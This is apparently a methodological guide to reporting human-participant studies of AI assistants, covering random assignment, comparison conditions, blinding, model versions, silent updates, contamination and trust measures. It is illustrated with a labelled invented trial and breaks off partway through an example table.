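> We recruited participants through the online panel Prolific between 2 and 20 March 2026. The advertisement read "Solve ten problems online, about an hour, $15" and did not mention AI. Panel members could take part if they were at least 18, lived in the United States and had an approval rate above 98%. We accepted people in order of arrival, so this is a convenience sample. Of the 212 people who opened the study, nine had taken part in our pilot, 27 left after reading the consent form, and 26 failed a two-question check on the rules about AI. We randomly assigned the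 other 150 and paid each of them $15, including the six who withdrew. The median session lasted 50 minutes, equivalent to $18 an hour. We paid no bonuses. The consent form explained that chance would decide who worked with an AI assistant, and that we would record typing, copying and pasting. The research ethics committee of Example University approved the study before recruitment began (reference 26-014). We did not know who the participants were, and the assistant's developer gave us neither money nor free access. Before recruitment, we registered two exclusion rules. We excluded anyone who failed both attention checks (two people, both in the assistant condition) and anyone in the unaided condition who copied a problem and pasted at least ten words from outside the study page (two people). At the end, we asked everyone in the unaided condition whether they had used AI, and only one person,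 whom we had excluded for pasting, said yes. No two participants shared an internet address, but we could not have detected a chatbot on a participant's phone from our logs. In the supplement, we repeat the main analysis with the four excluded people included.

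## What participants were shown, told and asked to do

Rong and colleagues want reports to give the "exact conditions" of a study but do not list what that covers. HEDS, the form by Belz and Thomson, requires researchers to describe any training, link to a copy of the page participants saw, and state the time limits, the place and whether people could ask questions. It has no question on how researchers assigned people to conditions.

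A report of a study that compares conditions needs about ten items. If any of them is missing, a reader can attribute the result to something other than the AI.

| What to describe | Rival explanation if the report omits it |
|---|---|
| How the researchers assigned people to conditions | The groups differed from the start |
| What the comparison group could use | That group lacked tools everybody normally has, or used AI too |
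| Order of conditions and tasks | People improved with practice or grew tired |
| Instructions, word for word | The wording revealed which result the researchers hoped for |
| Training and practice | One group had learned how to do the task |
| Screenshots of the interface | One group had a clearer page |
| Time limits | One group ran out of time |
| Place and device | Small screens or noise lowered some scores |
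| Whether people could ask questions | The researchers' answers helped some people |
| Who knew which condition a person was in | People tried harder, or markers were kinder, because they knew |

### Random assignment

"We randomly assigned participants" can describe a sound procedure or a poor one. Suppose the researchers in the invented trial had given the assistant to the first 75 people who arrived and called that random. People who join an online study quickly may be those who take part in many, so the assistant group might have scored higher because they had more practice at online tests.

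To split 150 people at random into two equal groups, researchers can write "assistant" on five cards and "no assistant" on five more, shuffle them, deal one to each of the next ten arrivals, and repeat. Fifteen rounds put 75 people in each condition. Flipping a coin for each person would also be random, but it would produce equal groups only about one time in 15. Dealing the cards in blocks of ten also spreads both conditions evenly over the recruitment period, so neither group gets most of the weekend participants.

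A weakness of this method is that anyone who has seen nine cards of a block knows the tenth. A researcher who admits people by hand could then make a promising applicant wait until the card for the preferred condition comes up. A report should therefore state who or what dealt the cards and whether anyone could see the next one.

### Order and the Latin square

When participants see several conditions, the order needs the same care. In a within-subject version of the trial, everybody might solve one set of problems unaided, then one with a search engine, then one with the assistant. If practice alone leads to one more correct answer in the second round than in the first, and two more in the third, an assistant that doesn't help will seem to add two correct answers.

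A Latin square prevents this. It is a grid in which every condition appears once in each row and once in each column:

| | First round | Second round | Third round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Unaided | Search engine | Assistant |
| Group 2 | Search engine | Assistant | Unaided |
| Group 3 | Assistant | Unaided | Search engine |

Each condition now gets practice bonuses of zero, one and two answers, once each. The average bonus is one answer for every condition, so it cancels out when the researchers compare them.

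The square doesn't deal with everything people carry from one round to the next. Unaided work comes straight after the assistant in groups 2 and 3, but the search engine never does. If people learn a method from the assistant that earns them one extra answer in the next round, the unaided average rises by two-thirds of an answer, and the assistant's apparent benefit over unaided work shrinks by the same amount. Adding three more groups that work through the same orders backwards splits the effect equally between the other two conditions, but the assistant's lead over each is still a third of an answer too small. If researchers expect people to learn a lot from the assistant, a between-subject design is safer.

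The order in which participants see things can also change their attitudes. Rong and colleagues describe a study by Nourani and colleagues in which people who saw a system's weaknesses first used its explanations less than people who saw its strengths first. A report should give the orders used, the number of people in each, and whether the sets of problems also rotated across conditions. Without rotation, one condition may have had the easiest set.

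*HumanVQA*, the audit of benchmark reports for models that interpret images, includes an experiment with a much larger rotation, in which 96 versions moved every question through every condition. The software assigned versions to the 100 online participants at random without balancing them, so 16 versions went to two participants each and 12 went to none. The paper reports these numbers and shows that every question still received at least four answers in every condition.

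### What the comparison group had

"Without AI" can mean at least three things. If the comparison group has no help, the trial measures whether the assistant is better than working alone. If the group has a search engine, the trial measures whether the assistant is better than what most people would otherwise use. If it has an older assistant, the trial measures whether the new one is an improvement. An assistant that adds three correct answers compared with pen and paper might add only one compared with a search engine.

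Rong and colleagues point out that if a study compares several kinds of explanation without an unaided group, one kind will always come out best, even if none of them helps people more than no explanation would. They also suggest random explanations as a baseline, to test whether people respond to an explanation's content or merely to being given one.

McCaslin and colleagues interviewed people who had run uplift trials and found that some define the comparison condition as the online resources of 2023. A search engine no longer provides that condition, because search engines now show AI summaries and many web pages contain AI-written text. Participants in the comparison group can also hear about a chatbot's answers from somebody in the other group or, in a study that lasts several days, use a chatbot after hours.

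*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines its no-AI condition unusually precisely. The paper reports a small trial run alongside CORE-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can rerun the code behind published research. Participants tried to reproduce one result from a paper, with or without an AI agent. Those without it could use documentation, forums, ordinary web search and non-generative autocomplete. They could not use chatbots, AI coding tools or AI search summaries, and had to add "-ai" to every Google search to suppress the summaries. Another team could copy these rules, although they don't exclude web pages written by AI.

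The condition with AI needs just as full a description. Nadgir and colleagues call theirs human-agent collaboration, but in 19 of the 25 sessions the agent did all the work once a person had started it. So the trial's main result, that unaided sessions lasted 2.11 times as long, mostly compares a person with an agent. Readers can tell how much the agent did because participants recorded who did each step.

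### Instructions, practice and questions

Researchers can reveal what they hope to find through a smile, a tone of voice or a phrase such as "our new assistant". Rong and colleagues recommend a written script for the whole session, partly to remove such cues. The script is also the easiest thing to publish. HEDS has a box for the exact words that people see while they work. The exact words are better than a summary because researchers rarely notice their own hints.

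Publishing the instructions also lets readers spot problems in the wording. Nadgir and colleagues publish the text they gave to both the participants and the agent. One rule tells the reader to stop after two or three failed attempts to fix the same error and report the problem, "so we can figure it out together". This makes sense for an agent with a human partner, but participants working alone had nobody to report to, and some may have wondered whether they were supposed to give up. The effect was probably small, since these participants had helped to design the trial, but outsiders repeating it would need different wording.

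Unequal practice is harder to spot. If the assistant group in the invented trial watched a demonstration of the assistant solving a sample problem, they would learn how to solve that kind of problem as well as how to use the tool. The researchers would then attribute the effect of that lesson to the assistant. They can avoid this by giving both groups the same practice problems and limiting any extra training to the tool's controls. HEDS counts even the explanations on a start page as training, which is sensible because a worked example there can have the same effect.

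Whether participants may ask questions matters more in a trial of AI than in other studies, because the assistant can answer questions too. If a problem is badly worded, people with the assistant can find out what it means, while the others have to guess. Part of the assistant's benefit would then disappear if the researchers wrote clearer problems. HEDS covers this with tick boxes, but the label of one says people can ask questions "during the evaluation", while its explanation refers to questions before they start. A sentence in the report on who could ask, when, and what kind of answer they got is clearer.

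### Screens and time limits

The *HumanVQA* audit covered the 101 reports behind the benchmarks in a widely used testing toolkit as of January 2026. A language model found the relevant passages, and a researcher checked every entry. Of the 49 reports that give a human baseline, 28 do not state how many people took part. Only one gives the screen resolution, and only one gives a time limit. Of the 47 numerical human scores, 40 are above 70%. The paper acknowledges that the studies themselves may have been careful, but the reports don't give enough detail to repeat them.

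To find out how much such details matter, the same researchers collected their own baselines from 100 online participants, who answered questions about 960 pictures from ten benchmarks. Each picture either flashed for 80 milliseconds, generally too short for an eye movement, or stayed until the person chose to continue. The question came either before the picture or only after it. Every question had two possible answers, so guessing would average 50% correct.

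| | Question only after the picture | Question before the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Picture shown for 80 milliseconds | 66.9% correct | 68.7% correct |
| Picture shown until the person continued | 75.8% correct | 81.0% correct |

Of the 20 AI models tested on the same questions, 13 beat people who had a brief look and saw the question afterwards, but only six beat people who read the question first and took their time. Whether the other seven beat humans therefore depended on the conditions people worked under, which almost no benchmark report describes. On one benchmark, the gap between the two human conditions reached 24 points.

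This probably overstates the doubt about published baselines, since few benchmark developers would have flashed their pictures for a fraction of a second. The difference of about five points between the two untimed conditions is a better guide to the effect an unreported choice might have. The answer format had a larger effect. On 192 of the questions, people scored 16 to 21 points lower when they chose from the original two to five options, partly because guesses were less likely to be right. Widening the pictures from 2.5 to 6.7 inches raised accuracy by only 2.7 points.

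The researchers could not reproduce every published score. V\*, a benchmark about small details in large pictures, reports human accuracy of 98.95%, but people in the new experiment reached at most 60.6%. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different numbers of questions and different answer formats, but the new test had fewer answer options, which should have made it easier. The most likely reason for the lower score is that participants in the new experiment saw the pictures at a fixed size and could not zoom in. V\* is the only benchmark whose report gives the screen resolution, but that was not enough to make its score repeatable.

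Planned conditions can differ from what people actually saw. The online participants used 30 different screen resolutions, so the researchers had them match a box on the screen to a credit card, which kept the pictures the same physical size. They also logged how long each picture stayed on screen. The median was 83.9 milliseconds for people at home and 87.4 for another 20 people in the laboratory, where 16% of the pictures lasted more than 100 milliseconds, probably because eye-tracking software was running in the same browser. Without the logs, most readers would have assumed that the laboratory timing was more exact.

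For human baselines, McCaslin and colleagues recommend reporting the time allowed, the time people typically spent and the resources they had. A short time limit can lower the human score, which makes the AI look more capable, and in their field more dangerous, than it is. In an uplift trial, a time limit can instead understate how much the AI helps. Nadgir and colleagues stopped every session at three hours. Five of the 25 unaided sessions reached that limit and none of the assisted ones did, so the true difference in speed is probably larger than the measured one.

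### When participants know their condition

Blinding means keeping people from knowing which condition a participant is in. Drug trials do this with dummy pills, but participants can tell whether they are working with an AI agent. Knowing this can change how they behave. Those without the agent may feel unfairly treated and make less effort, and enthusiasts may work faster with it.

The CORE-Bench trial had a severe form of this problem, because its five participants also co-wrote the paper. Each of them attempted ten of the 20 papers, five with the agent and five without. Two or three people attempted each paper, with at least one in each condition, and both the assignments and the order of work were random. Random assignment made the comparison fair in other respects, but it could not stop the participants from wanting one condition to do better, a risk that Nadgir and colleagues acknowledge.

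The researchers hid what they could from participants. The five participants had also chosen the papers, so nobody received one they had come across while choosing. Other researchers had already tried to reproduce the social science papers, but participants did not know whether those attempts had fully succeeded. Every session ran on a standard setup that participants reset each time.

To compensate for the rest, the team recorded and published detailed terminal logs of the sessions in both conditions. After each session, the participant filled in a questionnaire of more than 100 questions, including when the session started and ended, who carried out each step, what went wrong and who solved it. A sceptic can search the logs for long pauses in the unaided sessions or for commands that someone working quickly would not type. The logs don't show what participants read in a browser or whether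 they were trying their best. The questionnaire is weaker evidence because the five participants answered it themselves.

Expectations alone probably don't explain the twofold difference in the CORE-Bench trial, since participants would have had to work at about half their normal speed without the agent. Developers in METR's first trial also knew when they had AI and expected it to speed them up, but they took longer with it. But because the CORE-Bench trial had only five participants, all with a stake in the paper, it is better evidence that the agent saved these people time than of how much time it would save others. Recruiting even a few people with no stake would have helped more than extra logs.

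In larger studies, researchers can withhold more information. They can avoid telling participants what they expect to find, and avoid telling graders which condition an answer came from. If every group has an assistant and only the version differs, they can often keep participants from knowing which version they have. A report should state separately what participants and graders knew, because "blinded" could refer to either.

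### One condition, written twice

Here is a short description of the unaided condition in the invented trial:

> People in the control condition solved the problems without AI. They received instructions and had limited time.

Here is one that another team could follow. The letters mark what the short version leaves out.

> (a) The study software assigned people to conditions from a list that a script had shuffled in blocks of ten, with five places per condition in each block. No researcher could see the next place. (b) People in the unaided condition could use pen, paper and the calculator on the page. (c) Everyone solved the same ten word problems (see the supplement), one per page, in an order that the software shuffled for each person. They typed a number and one or two sentences of explanation. (d) Every page in the unaided condition read: "Solve this problem yourself. You may use the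 calculator below. Please do not use AI, websites or other people's help." In the assistant condition it read: "Solve this problem. You may use the calculator and the assistant below as much or as little as you like. Please do not use other AI, websites or other people's help." (e) Beforehand, everyone solved the same two practice problems unaided and saw the answers. People in the assistant condition then had one minute to try the chat window. (f) The supplement contains screenshots of every page. The two versions differed only in the instruction and the chat window. (g) Each problem had a limit of five minutes, with a visible clock. People could move on sooner but could not go back. (h) They worked in one sitting, on their own laptop or desktop computer, wherever they liked. (i) They could report technical faults through a message box, but we did not answer questions about the problems.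 (j) Participants knew their own condition, and the consent form had told them about the other. We had no live contact with them.

| Mark | What a second team might do with only the short version |
|---|---|
| (a) | Let people choose their condition |
| (b) | Allow a search engine, AI summaries included |
| (c) | Write much harder problems |
| (d) | Tell people that they will "have to manage" without the assistant |
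| (e) | Train only the assistant group |
| (f) | Put all ten problems on one long page |
| (g) | Allow an hour in total, so that slow people never reach the last problems |
| (h) | Use a supervised classroom, where secret chatbot use is difficult |
| (i) | Explain the problems to anyone who asks |
| (j) | Keep the unaided group from learning that others have an assistant |

Any of these choices could change the gap between the groups, and a team repeating the study could not tell that its version differed from the original.

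The long version also lets readers find flaws in the trial. Only the unaided instruction contains the word "yourself", which might sound stern enough to discourage some people, and only the assistant group had an extra minute before starting. Neither is likely to matter much, but a team repeating the trial can correct both.

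## Which AI system was used and how it was configured

The long description of the invented trial leaves out the assistant. Adding that participants "used ChatGPT" would not help much, because that product name covers many systems.

### What a product name hides

"ChatGPT" can refer to several models, such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o, each with several dated versions, as Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues point out in *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*. Other models come in several sizes under one version number, and the sizes differ widely in performance. The same model can also behave differently on the provider's website than through its API, the interface other software uses to call it, because the website may add its own instructions, filters and memory.

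Participants use the whole system, and the model is only one part of it. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) lists hidden instructions, filters, web search and hidden reasoning steps among the parts a provider may add. If people do better with such a system, researchers can't tell whether the model or another part, such as web search, caused the improvement. A trial can still test whether the product helps people, but the researchers should not describe its result as the effect of a particular model.

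In the invented trial, the researchers could describe their system like this:

| What to state | Entry for the invented trial | What a second team might otherwise use |
|---|---|---|
| Provider and exact version | Example AI, "example-4-2026-01-15" | A newer or smaller model with a similar name |
| Access route | The provider's API, through a chat window on the study page | The provider's website, with its extra features |
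| Dates of use | 2 to 20 March 2026 | The same version after a change to its filters |
| System prompt | "Help the user solve the problem. Use at most 150 words." | An assistant that gives hints but no answers |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.7, at most 500 tokens (pieces of words) per reply | More random answers, or longer ones |
| Tools and web access | None | An assistant that can look up the problems |
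| Memory | A new conversation for each problem | An assistant that remembers earlier problems |
| Filters | The provider's standard ones, which we could not inspect; 3 refusals in 1,148 messages | An assistant that refuses more often |
| Fine-tuning (extra training on chosen examples) | None | A model with extra training on similar problems |

Temperature controls how random a model's replies are. Feuerriegel and colleagues warn that replies can vary even at a temperature of zero, and that some models, such as GPT-5, no longer let users set a temperature. If the setting was unavailable, the report should say so, because readers could mistake a blank for an oversight.

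Safety filters are easy to overlook. The developers of the behavioural science checklist merged a separate draft item on safety layers and moderation into the item on customization. In an uplift trial, refusals can waste participants' time, but only in the assistant condition. Researchers can count these refusals even though they usually can't see the provider's filters.

### Live and prepared output

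The assistant in the invented trial answers whatever people type, so participants see different replies. In other studies, researchers generate the output beforehand and show it as fixed text. A report must state which method was used, because a study with live output tests the system in use, including how well people ask for help, while a study with prepared output tests only how people react to certain texts.

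If participants see output generated in advance, the report should state how many outputs the researchers generated, how they chose which to show, and who made the choice. Selection can make a model look much better than it is. If a model answers a problem correctly 70% of the time, and the researchers generate five answers and show a correct one whenever there is one, participants will see a correct answer 99.8% of the time (1 − 0.3⁵). Reporting only that "we showed participants the model's answers" would be true but misleading. Discarding answers in the wrong format is also a form of selection, and the behavioural science checklist has an item for it.

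The report should also say whether everyone saw the same AI answers. If 71 people all see the same answer to problem four and it happens to be wrong, recruiting more people won't average out that chance error. The researchers could instead save 20 answers to each problem and show each person one at random. The report would then give the number of people who saw each answer.

### The system's own accuracy

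Readers can't interpret how well people did with an assistant unless the report also gives the assistant's own accuracy on the same problems. Suppose people with the assistant solve eight problems out of ten. If the assistant alone solves nine or more, people would have done better to copy its answers. If it solves six, they corrected some of its mistakes or managed without it. The assistant's accuracy also helps to explain a null result, which could mean that people received poor help or ignored good help.

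For *Reporting and Reviewing LLM-Integrated Systems in HCI*, Felix Navarro, Syriani and Arawjo (2026) interviewed 18 human-computer interaction (HCI) researchers who had built systems on language models. Fourteen said that papers on such systems now need a technical test as well as a user study. In a shorter companion paper, *Guidelines for Reporting and Reviewing LLM-Integrated Systems in HCI*, Felix Navarro and colleagues suggest trying the system on about 30 to 100 typical inputs and describing its failures. Their example paragraph reports a system that was right in 43 of 50 cases (86%). With only 50 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 74% to 93%. That range is narrow enough for a sanity check but too wide to show whether people beat the system by a small margin.

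In the invented trial, the researchers could give the assistant each of the ten problems 20 times, using the study's settings. They should report the success rate for each problem, because an average of 90% could come from occasional errors on every problem or from failing one problem every time. They should also grade the replies participants received, because participants may describe a problem badly or leave out half of it.

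Sometimes nobody knows the right answers. Nadgir and colleagues had no verified results for the papers their participants tried to reproduce, other than those in the papers themselves. They could measure how much time the AI agent saved but not whether the work was correct, which they list as a limitation.

### Updates during the study

A version name can be an alias, which the provider may point to a new model at any time, or a snapshot, which refers to one fixed version. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) checked what nine providers disclose. All nine had dated or numbered identifiers, and five documented one that users could pin, but only two listed the snapshots their aliases currently point to. For example, DeepSeek has used the name "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 but has replaced the model behind it several times.

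Such replacements can change results. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared older and newer versions of models that grade essays, and the severity of the grades shifted in all five comparisons. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement, rose by 0.025 to 0.059 from Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5, then fell by 0.090 to 0.128 from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6. A newer version may therefore be worse for a particular job.

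Pinning a snapshot helps, but the provider can still change the instructions, filters or computing setup around the model. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), a pinned model behaved differently in August than it had in June. One part of the measured bias had halved while another had stayed the same, so a single overall score could have hidden the change. The researchers advise recording dates and keeping reference results that would reveal such a change.

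*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment run eight times in May and eight times in June with the same dated version of GPT-4o. The effect had an average strength of 1.18 in May and was exactly zero in every June run. After checking that the procedure and version name were the same, the researchers attribute the change to an unannounced model update. They may be right, but a fault elsewhere in the software could also produce eight exact zeros.

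Updates can also interrupt a trial. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. One described "a lot more refusals from the same exact model" after planning had begun, and could no longer get the earlier snapshot. Paskov and colleagues argue that if an update reaches everyone in the AI condition at once, the comparison may stay fair, but the trial then measures the effect of a changing system. If some participants get the new version while others still have the old one, the condition is no longer the same for everyone in it.

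The invented trial ran for 19 days. If the provider had updated the assistant on day ten, the blocks of ten would have kept the two conditions balanced before and after the update, and the researchers could have reported the difference between conditions for each period. But with about 35 people per condition in each half, they would probably have missed any change in that difference smaller than about one standard deviation. A cheaper and more sensitive check is to send the assistant the same ten problems every morning, save the replies, and publish any change, which takes 190 calls over the whole trial.

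### When the model is gone

Michaelov and colleagues point out that two versions of GPT-3.5 that researchers compared in 2023 are no longer available. They still recommend reporting the version and the date, mainly so that readers know when not to expect the same behaviour.

How much readers can still check depends on what the researchers saved:

| Question about the invented trial | After the assistant's withdrawal |
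|---|---|
| Did the researchers calculate the gap correctly? | Readers can check, given the scores and the code |
| Did they mark people's answers correctly? | Readers can check, given the answers |
| How often was the assistant wrong, and how often did people believe it? | Readers can check, given the conversations |
| Did the assistant change during the trial? | Readers can look for signs, given the daily test replies |
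| Would it have done better with a clearer system prompt? | Nobody can find out |
| How accurate would it be on harder problems? | Nobody can find out |
| Would it help 150 new people as much? | Nobody can find out |

If the original model is no longer available, another team could still repeat a study that used prepared output, but would have to choose a different model to repeat one that used a live assistant. A different result may then be due to the new model, while a matching result shows that the finding holds for more than one assistant.

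Models that anyone can download are safer in this respect. Michaelov and colleagues advise researchers to note where and when they downloaded the model, keep a copy if possible, and report the hardware and software, which can also affect the output. Many HCI researchers still prefer commercial models. Felix Navarro and colleagues heard that downloadable models were often slower or performed worse, and a slow assistant can change how people behave in a study.

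### Who actually used AI

Random assignment determines only who is given the assistant. Some participants who have it will ignore it, and some who don't will use another chatbot. In a clinical trial, by contrast, a patient who doesn't get the drug probably can't get it elsewhere, as one of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees remarked.

In the invented trial, 64 of the 71 people with the assistant sent it at least one message, and they consulted it on 460 of their 710 problems (65%). A report should give both figures, because the first alone doesn't show whether people tried the assistant once or relied on it throughout. It should also give the best available figure for use in the other condition and explain how the researchers obtained it.

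Use on the wrong side and non-use on the right side both shrink the measured gap. If using AI adds the same number of correct answers for everybody, then

measured gap = effect of using AI × (share using AI in the assistant condition − share using AI in the other condition).

With a true effect of three extra correct answers, the gap would be:

| Used AI in the assistant condition | Used AI in the other condition | Measured gap |
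|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 3.0 |
| 90% | 0% | 2.7 |
| 90% | 20% | 2.1 |
| 70% | 20% | 1.5 |
| 70% | 40% | 0.9 |

At 1.5, the gap is half its full size, and a trial would need four times as many people to detect it.

Kelly and colleagues recommend making the main comparison by assigned condition, whatever people did afterwards. This intention-to-treat analysis measures the effect of *offering* the assistant. As a check, researchers can estimate the effect of *using* it among people whose use depended on the offer. They divide the gap in outcomes between the conditions by the difference in the shares of people who used the assistant. In the table's fourth row, that gives 1.5 / (0.7 − 0.2) = 3.0.

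Excluding the people who broke the rules may leave the measured gap as wrong as before, although it looks simpler and some of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested it. For example, suppose the unaided condition has 70 people, of whom 50 would solve six problems and 20 would solve only three. If the 20 weak solvers use a chatbot that adds three correct answers, all 70 average six. The assistant condition has the same mix of people, but all of them use the chatbot, so they average 8.14. The measured gap is then 2.14 instead of 3, and excluding the 20 rule-breakers leaves it at 2.14 because the remaining 50 also average six. Dividing 2.14 by the difference between the conditions in the share of people using AI (1 − 20/70) recovers the true effect.

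The invented trial breaks Kelly and colleagues' rule because its main analysis excludes two people in the unaided condition who pasted text from elsewhere. If each had scored three problems above that condition's average, including them would raise the average by less than a tenth of a problem. Excluding them is therefore harmless, but it would not be if there were 20 such people.

The correction requires an accurate count of the participants who used AI. If only five of the 20 participants who cheated admitted it, the estimate would be 2.3. Xu and Malkin found on Prolific that people may not admit it. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees proposed an "amnesty" after the study, in which people can admit to using AI without losing their pay, as well as restricted laptops and networks that block chatbot sites. The laptop and network restrictions work in a laboratory but not for people at home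 with a phone.

Researchers also have to define "use". Kelly and colleagues give the example of using the assigned tool on more than 80% of tasks. That definition suits the invented trial badly, because its instructions allowed people to use the assistant "as much or as little as you like". Somebody who consulted it on only the four hardest problems may have got nearly all the benefit. If the gap were 2.4 and 40% of people passed the 80% mark, the correction would imply that each of them gained six correct answers. That is hardly possible if people solve five of the ten problems unaided. It is safer to count anyone who sent a message as a user and to report how many problems each person used the assistant on.

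### How much detail is reasonable

The HCI advice, the behavioural science checklist and the interviews by Paskov and colleagues overlap on exact versions but differ on most other details.

| | Felix Navarro and colleagues | Feuerriegel and colleagues | Paskov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the advice | 18 interviews with authors, comments from six senior researchers | Two rounds of voting, by 68 and then 80 experts | 16 interviews with people who run uplift studies |
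| Version | Exact name and version | Exact version, access date and access route | Snapshots that providers keep fixed for the whole study |
| Prompts | Those that matter to the claims | Exact prompts and system instructions | No specific rule |
| Conversations | No specific rule | Optional | Detailed logs, useful for later checks |
| Confidential details | In appendices, or privately to reviewers | As full an account as is feasible | Different levels of detail for different readers |
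| Use of AI by the wrong group | Not covered | Not covered | A central concern |

Sources disagree most clearly about which prompts to report. Felix Navarro and colleagues reject blanket rules to publish every prompt, because some systems contain dozens or hundreds. Their interviewees would leave out the prompt behind a simple "summarise" button but include any prompt on which a claim depends. Many of them aim for "soft reproducibility", meaning that another team could recreate the interaction with a different model, but they expect more detail in sensitive fields such as health. Feuerriegel and colleagues make exact prompts a standard item to report, except for agents, where verbatim prompts may be impractical and code or configuration files can replace them.

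Selective reporting relies on authors to judge which prompts matter, and they have reasons to be lenient with themselves. One interviewee recalled that a small change to a prompt had disrupted a workshop, but the paper didn't mention this. The interviewees were also mostly authors who felt that reviewers already demanded too much. But the dispute hardly affects an uplift trial with one assistant and one system prompt, because the prompt takes up only a few lines.

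The behavioural science checklist is weak in a different way, because it makes saving conversations optional. Its developers cut 29 draft items to 14 to keep it short, and this item did not get the two-thirds vote it needed. That makes sense for a study that used a model to sort survey answers. But in a trial with a live commercial assistant, the conversations are the only record of what the participants received, so researchers should treat at least saving them as compulsory.

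Paskov and colleagues find that the main obstacle to reporting is often outside researchers' control. Researchers can't report an update that the provider never announced, and some can't publish what they know for commercial or security reasons. Three of the 16 studies the interviewees discussed will probably never be made public. The proposed remedies include contracts that protect the right to publish, although a small team may have little power to negotiate one with an AI company. Only one interviewee worked at such a company, so the paper has little information about what providers would accept.

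Researchers can usually publish some details of a study even when others must stay confidential. For example, researchers running a trial on biological weapons could publish the model's version, the dates, the settings and the rates of use, and show the tasks and conversations only to reviewers who have agreed to keep them secret. Researchers should write "unknown" in the table for anything they don't know, such as the provider's hidden instructions.

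## What was measured and how scores were combined

In the invented trial, people with the assistant solved 7.0 of the ten problems on average, and people without it solved 6.0. To calculate these averages from 1,400 answers, the researchers had to decide what counted as a correct answer, what to do with blanks, and whether to average over people or over answers. A report has to state these decisions because other reasonable ones could have led to different averages.

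### The question people answered

A construct is what researchers want to know about, such as skill, trust or fluency. A measure is what they record in its place. Researchers can't record trust directly, so they might record the number a participant ticks on a scale beside the statement "I trust the assistant's answers". Readers need to know the exact measure to judge how well it represents the construct.

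HEDS thoroughly covers how to report measurements in rating studies. For each quality that people rate, researchers enter its name and definition exactly as raters saw them, the question on the screen during each rating, the number and range of possible answers, and whether raters judged one text at a time or compared several. Belz and Thomson warn that the name of a quality is not enough, because two experiments can use the same name for different things.

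Reif, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *A Recipe for Arbitrary Text Style Transfer with Large Language Models*, had a model rewrite sentences in another style, such as more formal or more positive. Raters then judged whether each new sentence kept the meaning of the old one. Turning a complaint into praise changes its meaning, so the researchers told raters not to penalise changes that the requested style made necessary. Without that instruction, raters might mark down successful rewrites. A second team repeating the study could not tell from the words "semantic preservation" alone whether to give raters the same instruction.

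The form of the question may matter as much as its wording. Three experiments in the ReproNLP rounds measured meaning preservation. In two of them, raters chose which of two texts was closer in meaning to the original, and repetitions came close to the first results (average CV* of 4.11 and 6.15). In the third, by Reif and colleagues, raters scored each sentence on a 100-point slider, and the results were further off (average CV* of 29.86). The experiments also differed in their texts and numbers of raters, so the slider may not be the cause.

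Ratings on short scales generally seem to repeat well. Belz and colleagues list nine sets of ratings with a CV* under 11 (their text gives eight), and seven of the nine used scales with three or fewer possible answers. But one of the worst results came from a yes-or-no question.

A report should also give the label on each point of the scale, or at least on both ends. HEDS has no separate question on labels, but raters will use a 7 that means "completely" less often than a 7 that means "mostly". In the invented trial, the researchers could describe their measures like this:

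| Construct | Measure | Possible values | Behaviour or opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Problems on which the typed number matches the answer key | 0 to 10 | Behaviour |
| Reliance on the assistant | Share of consulted problems on which the person's answer matches the assistant's last reply | 0% to 100% | Behaviour |
| Trust in the assistant | Agreement with "I trust the assistant's answers", after the last problem | 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), with 4 as "neither" | Opinion |

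### Stated trust and observed trust

In their survey, Rong and colleagues found two ways of measuring trust. Some researchers use a questionnaire, either an established one such as Trust in Automation or a single statement like the one above. Others observe how often people's decisions match the model's.

The two can give different pictures. Suppose the 64 people who used the assistant in the invented trial gave it an average trust rating of 4.2, barely above neutral. Their behaviour on the 460 problems where they consulted it looks more trusting:

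| Assistant's reply | Problems | Person gave the same answer | Person gave a different answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 360 | 306 | 54 |
| Wrong | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| All | 460 | 366 | 94 |

People agreed with the assistant on 80% of these problems. They accepted 60% of its wrong replies and rejected 15% of its right ones. Rong and colleagues call the first mistake overtrust and the second undertrust. People who rejected a right reply always got the problem wrong, since each problem has one correct number. Rejecting a wrong reply helped in 24 of 40 cases. People would therefore have solved 30 more problems in total if they had accepted everything the assistant wrote. A report that gives only the agreement rate, or only the trust rating, leaves out both kinds of mistake and their effect on the number of problems solved.

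Agreement with the assistant doesn't prove reliance either, because someone who works out the answer and then sees the assistant confirm it counts as having followed its advice. Researchers can avoid this by having people commit to an answer before they see the advice, then counting how often they change it. But this alters the task, because people may stick with their first answer. The method also wouldn't suit the invented trial, where people ask for help whenever they like.

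Researchers also need to distinguish between how well people feel they understand a model and how well they do on a test of that understanding. In the studies that Rong and colleagues reviewed, explanations usually improved people's sense that they understood a model. Results were mixed when researchers tested that understanding, for example by having people predict the model's next output. Readers therefore need to know which measure a study used to judge the strength of a claim like "explanations improved understanding".

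### From one answer to a published average

Take one participant in the assistant condition of the invented trial:

1. On problem four, the participant types "12.5". A script compares this with the answer key, which also accepts "12.50", and records a 1.
2. The ten problem scores add up to 7, which is the participant's score.
3. The scores of all 71 people in the condition add up to 497, and 497 / 71 = 7.0.
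4. The 69 people without the assistant have a total of 414, or 6.0 each. The published gap is 1.0.

In a rating study, several raters usually judge each text, so researchers must first combine their answers into one score per text.

Blanks complicate the second step. Each problem had a limit of five minutes, and some people will have run out of time. The researchers could count a blank as wrong or leave it out. If they leave it out, people have answered different numbers of problems, and the researchers then have to choose between averaging over people and averaging over answers. Here are six people from a much smaller trial:

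| Person | Condition | Problems answered | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | With the assistant | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| 2 | With the assistant | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 3 | With the assistant | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 4 | Without it | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 5 | Without it | 8 | 6 | 75% |
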